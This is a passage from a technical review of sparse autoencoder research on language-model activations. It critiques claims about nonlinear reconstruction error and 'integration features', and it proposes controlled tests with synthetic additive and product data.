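The method worked well here, but it failed when Engels et al. built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. As they hid more features, the variance explained fell and then rose again, although it should have stayed the same because there was no noise. The method therefore depends on how the features are arranged.

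Engels et al. say random vectors are known to be a poor substitute for real activations. Sums of SAE directions are more realistic, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that they also differ from real activations. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect later layers, but the sums had no such stable region around them.

A more basic limitation for dual encoding is that none of these artificial activations contained product terms, so the experiment can't show which part of the error an interaction would end up in. Of the three sources that Engels et al. considered, introduced error is the best-supported explanation of the remainder, but they didn't simulate interactions as a fourth.

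### Candidates for the remainder

Before Engels et al. split SAE error into components, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* had suggested that the error might come from poor training, too few active units, a dense signal that SAEs can't learn, or a mistake in the basic assumptions. Claflin proposes a version of the last explanation.

**Dense noise.** SAEs are bad at reconstructing noise, and making them larger barely helps. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise and found that the error scaled as the number of units to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Making an SAE ten times larger would therefore reduce its error by about 9 percent on noise and 45 percent on real activations. Noise in the activations could explain why the total error seems to level off.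 Noise is a less natural explanation of the nonlinear error, because adding it to the artificial activations had little effect on the estimate of introduced error.

Engels et al. tested whether a weak encoder causes the SAE's errors. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good set of units for each activation, and kept the decoder and the number of active units the same. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but its nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main cause. The decoder could still be at fault, as it was in Barin-Pacela et al., where better encoders couldn't make up for wrong decoder directions.

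Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, show how large such mistakes can be. They generated exact sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 units. Two common types of SAE, including the JumpReLU type that Engels et al. used for Gemma, explained about 67 percent of the variance and found only 3 of the directions. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions on the same data, so the result depends heavily on the type of SAE. But with some types, about a third of the variance can go unexplained even when the data contain no noise, curves or interactions.

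An SAE's error on a curved feature should shrink as the SAE gets more units to cover the curve. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor on the error. If curved features were the main source of the nonlinear error, we wouldn't expect it to stay constant while the SAE grows from thousands of units to hundreds of thousands. Curved features may still contribute, especially if describing a curve well takes several active units at once.

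Dual encoding can explain why the nonlinear error stays constant as the SAE grows, since even a much larger SAE couldn't add a unit for every pair of features. But the experiments of Engels et al. don't favour this explanation over errors made by the SAE itself, because they didn't try to predict the error from products of unit values.

If pairwise interactions made up most of the nonlinear error, Claflin's nonlinear part and PolySAE should also have produced clearer gains, though both may have missed many weak interactions.

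Engels et al. predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error from the SAE reconstructions of the previous layer and of the components that write to layer 20. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50 percent, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is uncorrelated with the activation by construction. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the total SAE error, so any correlation between the nonlinear error and the total error must be balanced by an opposite correlation with the reconstruction.

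### Unexplained variance and unexplained behaviour

Later work examines the error's role in the model's computation rather than its size. Researchers now often trace a model's answer through *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input, and add *error nodes* for whatever the transcoders miss. Shi and colleagues report that, in work by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) on an 18-layer model, 39 percent of the influence running from input to output passed through error nodes when the transcoders spanned several layers, and 63 percent when each layer had a separate transcoder.

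These percentages aren't comparable with unexplained variance. A longer path is more likely to pass through an error node, so the total depends on path length as well as how much each transcoder misses. The percentages still show that the missing part affects the output. Marks and colleagues (2025), also reviewed in the survey, found that removing the error nodes from a model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance.

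A small part of an activation can also have a large effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's vector that most directly affects which words the model produces. This part contained only about 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept's vector, the second concept was among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped everything else. Shi and colleagues know of no replication, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether SAEs miss this part.

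A small reconstruction gain from product terms wouldn't by itself show that interactions are unimportant, because they could account for very little of the variance and still strongly affect the model's output. But KL divergence and cross-entropy loss measure the output directly, and Claflin's nonlinear part added a point or less on each.

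## Are the integration features the network's own?

Claflin found that after joint training, the SAE's units fell into two groups, which he interprets as identity features and integration features. In a separate experiment, he changed the value of a single unit in the NFM, and the language model's output shifted in a pattern that he takes to be an interaction between formality and emotion. He trained both the SAE and the NFM on the network's activations, so these patterns could come from fitting those models rather than from the network itself.

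### Two groups of units

Claflin looked for the specialisation his hypothesis predicts by calculating the squared norm, or squared length, of each unit's weight vector. The squared norms formed one group in the plain SAE, with an average of 0.395, and two groups in the joint model, with averages of about 0.05 and 0.37 and a dividing line at 0.2.

Every unit in the joint model has weights in the SAE and in the linear and nonlinear parts of the NFM. Claflin compared the average absolute size of the weights for the three components, expressing each as a share of the unit's total.

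| Squared norm | SAE (direct share) | Linear NFM | Nonlinear NFM | Both NFM parts (integration share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 49.7% | 82.8% |
| above 0.2 | 28.7% | 29.0% | 42.3% | 71.3% |

He concludes that the low-norm units specialise in integration and that the others contribute directly to the reconstruction. He thinks this confirms dual encoding, because nothing in the training specified this division.

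The division is not very sharp. The supposed identity units still have 71.3 percent of their weight in the NFM, only 11.5 percentage points less than the supposed integration units. Shifting weight between the SAE decoder and the linear NFM can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the data don't determine the first two columns of the table separately.

### Why the shares follow the norms

Across all units, the squared norm had a correlation of −0.987 with the integration share and +0.987 with the direct share. These are the same result, because the two shares add up to one and any correlation with one share must appear with the opposite sign for the other.

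The correlation is also largely built into the measure. Let $s$ be the average size of a unit's direct weights and $c$ the combined size of its NFM weights. Then

$$\text{direct share} = \frac{s}{s + c}$$

For any fixed $c$, this rises with $s$. If the squared norm describes the same direct weights, it also rises with $s$, so the two will be correlated even if no unit specialises in anything.

Suppose three units have direct weights of size 1, 2 and 3, and each has NFM weights of size 4. Their direct shares are 20, 33 and 43 percent. The squared norms of their direct weights are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, and have a correlation of 0.97 with the direct share and −0.97 with the integration share, even though all three units have NFM weights of the same size.

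If low-norm units specialised in integration, they should have a larger $c$. Claflin doesn't report $c$, but his averages allow a rough estimate. If the vectors in the two groups differ only in length, the direct weights of the high-norm group are about $\sqrt{0.37/0.05} \approx 2.7$ times as large. With equal $c$, the direct share would rise from 17.2 to about 36 percent. It rose only to 28.7 percent, so $c$ is about 1.4 times as large in the high-norm group.

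On this estimate, the units that Claflin calls integration features have smaller weights throughout the NFM than the identity features do, and the gap is proportionally largest in their direct weights. The estimate is crude because it uses group averages and assumes that the norms and the direct shares come from the same weights. But it shows that a unit can have a high integration share even when all its weights are smaller.

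Other ratios have the same weakness. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit of SAE methods, discusses a standard measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. A feature can get a perfect score even when its vector has almost no length, so Bal checks the length separately.

### Which weights, and how large they should be

It isn't clear which weights Claflin measured. He calls them "feature weight vectors", and once describes the direct contributions as coming from the SAE encoder. If he measured the encoder weights, their size doesn't show how much a unit contributes to the reconstruction, because those weights only determine when the unit fires and how strongly.

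The shares are also hard to reconcile with his report that the linear part has 94 percent of the average absolute weight in the NFM as a whole. In the table, the nonlinear part has the larger share in both groups. He may have scaled the weights differently in the two analyses, but he doesn't describe how.

Even if Claflin measured the decoder, the length of a decoder direction has no fixed meaning unless training constrains it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explain that a ReLU network computes the same function if a unit's value doubles and its outgoing weights halve. Standard SAE training removes this freedom by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. The vectors Claflin measured can't have had this constraint, because their squared norms are well below 1, so a unit with a short decoder direction may just fire more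 strongly.

TopK limits this kind of rescaling, because a unit with larger values is more likely to be among the K that stay active. Rescaling a unit can't explain the different shares if Claflin measured the decoder, because the unit's NFM weights would shrink by the same factor as its decoder weights. If Claflin measured the encoder, rescaling would change both the norms and the shares.

### Inactive units and short training

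One of the groups might consist mostly of units that never fire. Such a unit doesn't affect the loss, so training leaves its weights where they started. This can happen to most of an SAE's units if researchers do nothing to prevent it, and Claflin's loss has no term for reviving them.

The starting values make this more plausible. Claflin doesn't say how he initialised the weights. If he used PyTorch's defaults, an encoder vector in a model of this size would start with a squared norm of about 0.33, and a decoder vector with about 0.02. The 0.37 group would then be close to its starting point if he measured the encoder weights, and the 0.05 group would be if he measured the decoder weights. Comparing how often the units in each group fire would show whether this matters, but he doesn't report that comparison.

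A unit's weights can mislead us about its role even when the unit is active. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model with known features and, for each of 22 features, found the unit with the best-matching decoder direction. In the better SAE, two of these matches were almost perfect (cosine similarity above 0.999), yet neither unit fired when its matching feature was present alone. Both units fired for a different feature that pointed in the opposite direction.

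The groups might also be a temporary stage of training. Bal's first set of toy models included one with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so nothing forced features to share dimensions. Even so, after 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent 95 percent of the time, and about 82 percent when each was absent 99 percent of the time. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their weights take longer to settle.

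Claflin's joint model was trained for only about 1,600 updates. The two set-ups are too different for Bal's percentages to apply here, but units that rarely fire could be undertrained in the same way. If so, the low-norm group should shrink or disappear with longer training.

None of these explanations is complete, because they also have to account for the plain SAE, which had only one group. The difference between the two models is the best evidence for Claflin's reading. It is convincing only if both had the same initialisation, number of active units and length of training, and he only partly reports these details.

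### Different seeds, different units

The two groups could be real without the individual units in them being features of the network. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched units between the two SAEs and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same unit in the other SAE.

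SAEs with about 32,000 units on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their units, while SAEs with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted well when the unit would fire, but the unit's closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

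The overlap was lower for TopK than for ReLU SAEs. It fell as the number of units or active units increased, and rose with longer training. Claflin doesn't report a second run, but his joint model uses TopK with 1,024 active units and was trained briefly, so its units probably depend heavily on the seed.

This is a smaller problem for the two groups than for claims about single units. Two runs could learn different units and still produce the same distribution of norms. But when an argument depends on one unit, as in the clamping experiment, we need to know whether that unit would appear in another run.

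Defenders of SAEs can cite an earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which found its training runs robust to a change of seed across several layers and sparsity levels. Paulo and Belrose note that such results came from smaller SAEs that didn't use TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each unit's decoder direction reappeared in the other SAEs with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 percent of them. Most units reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

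The unstable units also mattered less. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones to compensate, but removing the unstable units still lowered explained variance and worsened the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable units mostly mentioned punctuation, capital letters and word fragments, while those of stable units more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

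The unstable units' directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, and this part was nearly the same across seeds, so the units were not just noise. The subspace was more reproducible than the individual units, as with the bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues. This suggests that the subspace is a property of the network, while the choice of directions within it comes from training.

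Seed dependence is a problem for reading single units as features, but it doesn't refute the additive view or support dual encoding, because the choice of directions can be ambiguous even when activations are exact sums.

### SAEs with nearly random directions

Good scores are not enough to show that an SAE's units are features of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which training must leave some parts at or near their random starting values. In the *frozen decoder*, the decoder directions do not change. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights do not change, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

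These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one unit | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing scores are accuracies. Causal editing tests whether changing unit values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others. The soft-frozen SAE's units also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE's.

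Korznikov and colleagues tried the soft-frozen version because decoder directions seemed to move little in ordinary training. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 25 million tokens, 5 percent of training, while most directions were still near their random starting points. The final figure was 0.86. Claflin used a fifth as many tokens for his joint training run. Claflin's directions may have moved faster because his model and training set-up were different, but he gives no evidence that they had settled.

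The results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of the 30 and on causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

The soft-frozen version can also learn more than its name suggests. They calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within the allowed distance of a given feature. But a direction can move towards a feature without reaching it. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, both of unit length, the decoder may learn

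$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's strong scores may therefore reflect real learning. The frozen decoder can't adapt in this way, and its editing score was much lower, though its probing score was still close to that of the trained SAE.

The two norm groups in the joint model also need this kind of baseline, because nobody has checked whether they still appear when part of the model stays random.

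### The clamping experiment

Changing a feature and observing the effect on the model usually gives stronger evidence than examining weights. In their survey, Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour. Claflin's clamping experiment does this. It also changes the nonlinear part, whereas PolySAE's steering test left out the interaction term.

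The experiment uses the sequential pipeline, so it doesn't test the two groups found in the joint model. Claflin started with texts generated by Google's Gemini, each formal or informal and emotional or neutral. He picked the two SAE units that responded most strongly to emotion and to formality. He then trained a second SAE, with 7,500 units, on the 300 numbers inside the nonlinear part of the NFM. Unit 4022 of this second SAE differed most across the four kinds of text.

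He measured this with an *analysis of variance*, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. The ratio, called F, was 26.72 for unit 4022, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) Searching 7,500 units makes a chance result likely, but multiplying the p-value by 7,500 to correct for this still gives only about 0.00002. The unit almost certainly responds to the kind of text. This doesn't show that it is an integration feature, because a unit that responded only to formality could get the same F.

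Claflin then clamped unit 4022 to multiples of its value and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities for the next token. He did this for four groups of words:

| | Neutral | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| **Casual** | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

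Claflin found an interaction (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), meaning that the difference between emotional and neutral words is not the same for formal words as for casual ones. He takes this as evidence that the unit combines formality and emotion nonadditively.

### How strong the result is

Claflin reports p-values and effect sizes for three clamping levels.

| Clamping level | p-value | Size of the interaction |
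|---|---|---|
| −4 × | 0.0273 | 0.0007 |
| 0 × | 0.0257 | 0.0001 |
| 4 × | 0.0397 | 0.0004 |

The usual p-value threshold of 0.05 applies to a single test. A simple correction for three tests divides it by three, which gives 0.0167, and none of the results has a p-value that low.

This correction may be too strict, because the three tests are nearly identical. If the levels multiply the unit's natural value, clamping to −4, 0 and 4 changes it by five, one and three times that value. If the output responds in proportion, the interactions should be in the ratio 5:1:3. An interaction of 0.00014 at level 0 would give 0.0007 at −4 and 0.00042 at 4, which matches all of Claflin's figures after rounding. The headline p-value of 0.027 also appears to be the result for −4, not a separate test.

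So it is fairer to treat the experiment as one result with a p-value of around 0.03 than as three confirmations. That is weak support for a new kind of feature, especially since Claflin could also choose the unit and the word lists. He mentions that another secondary unit, 2020, had smaller "interaction effects" than 4022. If he means effects on the output, he compared units on the outcome he was testing, which makes a low p-value more likely by chance.

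The effect is also tiny. Claflin doesn't give the units, but if the sizes are in logits, a change of 0.0007 would raise a word's probability from 10 percent to about 10.006 percent. A small effect is unsurprising for one unit within the nonlinear part, because that whole part makes only a small correction. But an effect this small doesn't support his claim that these features matter for behaviour.

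### One direction is enough

The pattern doesn't require the network to combine features. Clamping unit 4022 changes the reconstruction that Claflin puts into the model, and the later layers receive only the resulting vector. The same vector has the same effect on them whether an interaction component or an ordinary SAE unit produced the change.

Suppose a plain additive feature represents casual, emotional words, and increasing it raises their logits by 1 without changing the logits of the other groups.

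| | Neutral words | Emotional words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Casual** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two differences are unequal, so an analysis of variance shows an interaction between formality and emotion. But the edit only added one fixed direction, without multiplying anything. The interaction comes from how the experimenter sorted the words.

Claflin's results look much like this. He notes that the casual, emotional words moved in the opposite direction from the others and that this drives the interaction. His examples, "totally", "literally" and "absolutely", all add emphasis, so a single direction for emphatic adverbs could explain why they behave differently. The response to clamping was roughly proportional, which we would also expect from moving along one direction by different amounts.

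Showing that formality and emotion interact requires varying both features and finding that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Claflin varied one unit and compared its effects on different words. A difference in a unit's effect from word to word is another kind of interaction, which can occur even in a purely additive code.

Even when features interact in the output, the interaction could arise after the edited layer, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. A later neuron that fires only when formality and emotion are both present would produce an interaction, even if the activation it receives is an exact sum of features.

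### Controls and top-activating examples

In one of two controls, Claflin clamped weights in the linear part of the NFM and found no interaction across the word groups. He finds this unsurprising because that part is linear. But a linear part can move casual, emotional words on their own, as in the example above, so its linearity doesn't explain the result. The control does suggest that not every edit produces the pattern. Claflin doesn't report the size of the linear effects or test directly whether they differed from the effect of unit 4022.

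He also clamped unit 1113, which was active but didn't distinguish between the four kinds of text (F = 0.022). Clamping it had no systematic effect on the word groups, with p-values above 0.18. This control is useful but limited, because a unit unrelated to formality or emotion is the least likely to affect words chosen for those properties. Clamping a few hundred randomly chosen secondary units would show how often a p-value of 0.027 or lower occurs. If the test works as intended and none of the units has a real effect, about one in 37 should produce such a value.

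Claflin couldn't establish what the secondary units represent. Researchers usually start by looking at the texts that activate a unit most strongly, but for the secondary units these were repeatedly words like "that" or punctuation such as a closing bracket. He suggests that integration features may not correspond to the strongest activations in natural text, and that interpretability methods may therefore miss them. He adds that the small language model's behaviour was too unreliable for this kind of analysis even with the ordinary SAE.

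His explanation is possible. With 250 active SAE units there are 31,125 active pairs, and all of them feed into the same 300 numbers. The largest value of a secondary unit could come from any mixture of pairs, and might be weak evidence of the unit's usual role. But the failure is equally compatible with units that have no coherent role. Punctuation also commonly triggers the units that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be unstable across seeds. Unit 4022 comes from an SAE trained on the inside of an NFM, which was trained on the output of another SAE, and a different seed at any of the three stages might have produced a different unit.

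## A joint-training test that could tell the views apart

Claflin compared a model with interaction terms to one without them, but the two also differed in other ways. A better test would start with artificial data whose structure the researchers chose, include a control for each additive explanation of the gain, and only then move to a language model. Several of the groups discussed so far have run parts of this sequence, but none has run all of it.

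### Two artificial sources

The test needs artificial activations from two sources that are as alike as possible. In the *product source*, sample $t$ is a sum of feature directions plus a vector for every active pair:

$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\,w_i + P_t, \qquad P_t = \sum_{i<j} f_i(t)\,f_j(t)\,u_{ij}$$

The *additive source* uses the same features and directions, but takes the second part from another sample $s$, chosen at random:

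$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\,w_i + P_s$$

Both sources then contain the same vectors, equally often and at the same strengths. They differ only in whether $u_{ij}$ appears when features $i$ and $j$ appear together. In the additive source, each $u_{ij}$ acts as the direction of a separate feature unrelated to $i$ and $j$. The total variances can differ slightly because a product is correlated with its factors, but rescaling the activations fixes this.

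Each pair of features contributes little variance. If features are on 1 percent of the time and all vectors have length 1, a single feature contributes about 0.0099 and a pair of independent features about 0.0001. The test should therefore vary the share of the variance that comes from products, starting from zero, to find how large it must be before interaction terms lower the error. Running PolySAE on such data would help explain why its error on language models hardly changed, since we don't know whether it would have detected moderately strong interactions.

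*SynthSAEBench* already provides an additive source of realistic size. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. Many of the features form hierarchies, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". *SynthSAEBench* suggests building synthetic data under rival hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models.

In the benchmark, a specific feature's strength is multiplied by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average. If "dog" has an average strength of 5, a "golden retriever" feature drawn at strength 4 gets the value 4 when "dog" is at 5, and 2 when "dog" is at 2.5. The activation is still a sum of directions, because "golden retriever" has its own direction, so features can multiply each other's strengths in a purely additive code.

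### What SAEs recover when the features are known

Existing tests with known features show why reconstruction error can't be the only measure. On SynthSAEBench, the units of the best SAEs detected their matching features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract, although the SAEs had only 4,096 units for the 16,384 features.

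*Matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose units one at a time and subtract each unit's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered features less well. The paper concludes that these SAEs exploit the overlap between directions. Interaction terms also make a model more flexible, and the example with three directions 120 degrees apart shows that they can exploit overlap too.

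Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on the same benchmark. With K = 100, TopK explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.825. Matryoshka SAEs explained 84 percent and had the lowest similarity of the four, at 0.375, although they had recovered features best in the benchmark's own experiments. The ranking evidently depends on the training settings, so a test of interactions should use more than one type of SAE.

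The number of active units, K, also matters. Bal trained a network with 8 dimensions on 32 planted features, of which it stored 22, and then trained SAEs with 128 units on its activations. TopK SAEs with K = 4 closely matched all 22 features in all three runs. With K = 13, the reconstruction error was 34 times lower, but the SAEs matched only 11 percent of the features. Nobody knows the right K for a language model, so the comparison has to cover several values.

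In board games, the moves determine the position of every piece, so researchers can check what a trained network has learned against known properties of the board. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a network that reads chess moves. On a measure of how well single units identify board properties, the best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for SAEs trained on an untrained network. So the SAEs found some of what the network had learned, but far from all of it.

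A second measure, which rebuilds the board from the units, gave 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares. Without that control, it would have looked like evidence that the network already represented the board at that layer.

Researchers can also check the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect "oracle". Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights, and the third has its decoder directions shuffled among the units. The oracle has 4,096 of the true directions and returns the exact feature values, so a good score should rank it first. Shi and colleagues report that one standard score ranked it below 11 of the trained SAEs. A score for interactions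 needs the same check, with an oracle that has the product source's true pair vectors.

### A ladder of models

The next step is to fit a series of models to each source. All of them should train on the same activations in the same order, for the same number of updates and with the same K. Each needs its own tuned learning rate, because a second linear map can act like a higher learning rate for the decoder.

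| Model | What an improvement over the plain SAE could mean | Related experiments on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | baseline | standard |
| SAE with its decoder refitted by least squares | the decoder didn't suit its codes | none in Claflin's paper |
| SAE plus a second linear map from the code | the decoder trained faster or better | Claflin, with interaction terms |
| Wider SAE | the SAE lacked units | Engels et al., without interaction terms |
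| SAE plus a dense bypass | some of the activation isn't sparse | Engels et al., with the SAE fixed |
| SAE plus interaction terms | the activation depends on pairs, or the terms repair the SAE | Koromilas and colleagues |
| SAE plus interaction terms with shuffled pairs | the extra component helps without the right pairs | none in Claflin's paper |

Equal parameter counts matter because a larger model may fit better whatever its form. With Claflin's dimensions, an ordinary unit uses 6,400 parameters. The nonlinear part of his NFM has about 16 million parameters, equivalent to 2,500 units, and the second linear map has as many parameters as 25,000 units. Each richer model should therefore be compared with an SAE widened to match its parameter count.

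The dense bypass needs a further limit so that it can't just copy the input. A fair version compresses the activation to 300 numbers, as many as the nonlinear part of Claflin's NFM uses. Engels et al. suggest adding such narrow dense channels to SAEs because their results hint that some subspaces may be hard to learn.

The interaction component should return zero when only one unit is active, unlike PolySAE's squares and cubes.

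The shuffle of the pairs has to differ from token to token, because if the units were only renamed before training, the component would learn the same vectors under the new names. For example, the component could multiply each unit's value by values from another random token, so the value for "surprise" in a text about a birthday might be multiplied by the value for "diagnosis" in an unrelated text. The component keeps its size and still receives each unit's value, but the shuffle removes the information about which concepts occur together. If the component helps as much as it did with the real pairs, the gain didn't come from pairs.

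### Scoring the interaction terms

Let $E_{\text{add}}$ be the lowest error of any additive model on held-out tokens, and $E_{\text{int}}$ the error after adding interaction terms to that model and retraining it. The gain from interactions is

$$G = \frac{E_{\text{add}} - E_{\text{int}}}{E_{\text{add}}}$$

Suppose a plain SAE has an error of 0.20, the best additive model 0.15, and the model with interactions 0.14. The model with interactions has 30 percent less error than the plain SAE, but $G$ is only about 7 percent.

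Even a positive $G$ could come from terms that repair a faulty encoder. The additive source shows how large this effect is. If $G$ is 7 percent on the product source and 6 percent on the additive one, at most about one percentage point reflects real products. The test therefore relies on the difference, which should grow with the share of variance that comes from products. If it doesn't, the method can't detect interactions, and finding none in a language model would be little evidence that none exist.

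A second score uses pairs of features that never occur together in the training data. Researchers choose a few hundred pairs, remove every training sample that contains both members of a pair, and measure $G$ on the removed samples. This removes little data, because two independent features that are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens are both active on only about five tokens in 5 million. The score makes sense only if the product source builds its pair vectors from one short vector per feature, as an NFM does. If every pair had an unrelated random vector, no model could predict the vector of a new pair.

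The additive source is needed here too, both because SAEs can fail on new combinations of purely additive features and because a general fix for overlap can carry over to new pairs.

Every comparison needs several seeds for the data and the initial weights, and the models being compared should share them. Shi and colleagues report that single scores for two SAEs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of repeated evaluations before the difference is reliable. Averaging five independent evaluations for each SAE would reduce the required difference to about 1.8 standard deviations. Both thresholds account only for noise from repeating the evaluation, and retraining adds more.

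The artificial part of the test would need little compute. Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Seven models, two sources and five seeds make 70 runs, which would take about a day at that speed. The interaction models would take longer, and each further value of K would add another day.

### Moving to a language model

A language model has no additive counterpart to serve as a baseline, but researchers can build an approximate one from an SAE's reconstructions, which are exact sums of known directions and preserve which units occur together in real text. Adding each token's SAE error to a different token's reconstruction brings the variance closer to that of real activations. Researchers can then run the same ladder on the real activations and on this substitute. Including interactions would have to bring a clearly larger gain on the real activations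 than on the substitute.

The substitute is imperfect because it treats the SAE's units as the true features, so a test that doesn't involve an SAE is useful.

### A direct contrast between matched texts

Four matched sentences can show whether the activation for "surprise" and "birthday" together lies at the fourth corner of the parallelogram, as the additive view predicts:

- They planned a large family dinner.
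- They planned a surprise family dinner.
- They planned a large birthday dinner.
- They planned a surprise birthday dinner.

Researchers record the activation at the final full stop of each sentence. The distance and direction of the last activation from that corner is the *four-way contrast*:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{both}} - x_{\text{surprise only}} - x_{\text{birthday only}} + x_{\text{neither}}$$

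"Large" and "family" keep the sentences the same length (their tokens should match too), and their own additive contributions cancel. In this example, with invented activations, the first three sentences are the same in every case:

| Sentence | Plain sum | New direction | Weaker "surprise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| surprise only | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
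| birthday only | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| both | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | (2.5, 2, 0) |
| **Contrast** | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

In the second column, the combination adds something that neither concept adds alone, which rules out simple addition of the two features. There could still be a separate feature for surprise birthdays with the direction (0, 0, 1), because such a feature is indistinguishable from a product when values are only on or off.

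The third column is weaker evidence because the network may just represent "surprise" less strongly when the text also mentions a birthday. The additive view allows this, since a feature's value can depend on the whole text. The informative part of the contrast therefore lies outside the plane of the two concepts' directions.

The contrast needs many sentences and filler words because "large" and "family" could interact with each other or with the concepts being tested. The contrast also adds up the noise of four activations. If each activation entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in each entry of the contrast has a standard deviation of 1, and averaging over 100 sets of sentences reduces this to 0.1. Across the 3,200 entries of an OpenLLaMA activation, the remaining noise would still have a length of about 5.7, even if the true contrast were zero.

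To avoid mistaking noise for an interaction, researchers can split the sets in half, average the contrast in each half, and take the inner product of the two averages. Independent noise contributes zero to this product on average, while a real contrast contributes its squared length.

An untrained network is a useful control here, as it was for chess. Because its layers are also nonlinear, it may produce a nonzero contrast without having learned anything about surprises or birthdays, so only the contrast that appears with training would count as evidence.

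Claflin's texts were already suitable for this contrast because they covered the four combinations of formality and emotion. Computing it on their raw activations would have tested for an interaction without relying on a fitted model, if the texts were similar enough in other respects.

### Graded strengths and new pairs

If the contrast has length 1 when both concepts are at full strength, a product term and two kinds of pair feature give these lengths at lower strengths:

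| Strengths of the two concepts | Product term | Pair feature with a threshold, $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ | On/off pair feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | ¼ | 0 | 1 |

Some texts must express both concepts weakly, because weakening only one doesn't distinguish the product from the threshold. Researchers can estimate each concept's strength from texts that contain it alone, by measuring how far "mildly surprising" moves the activation compared with "astonishing".

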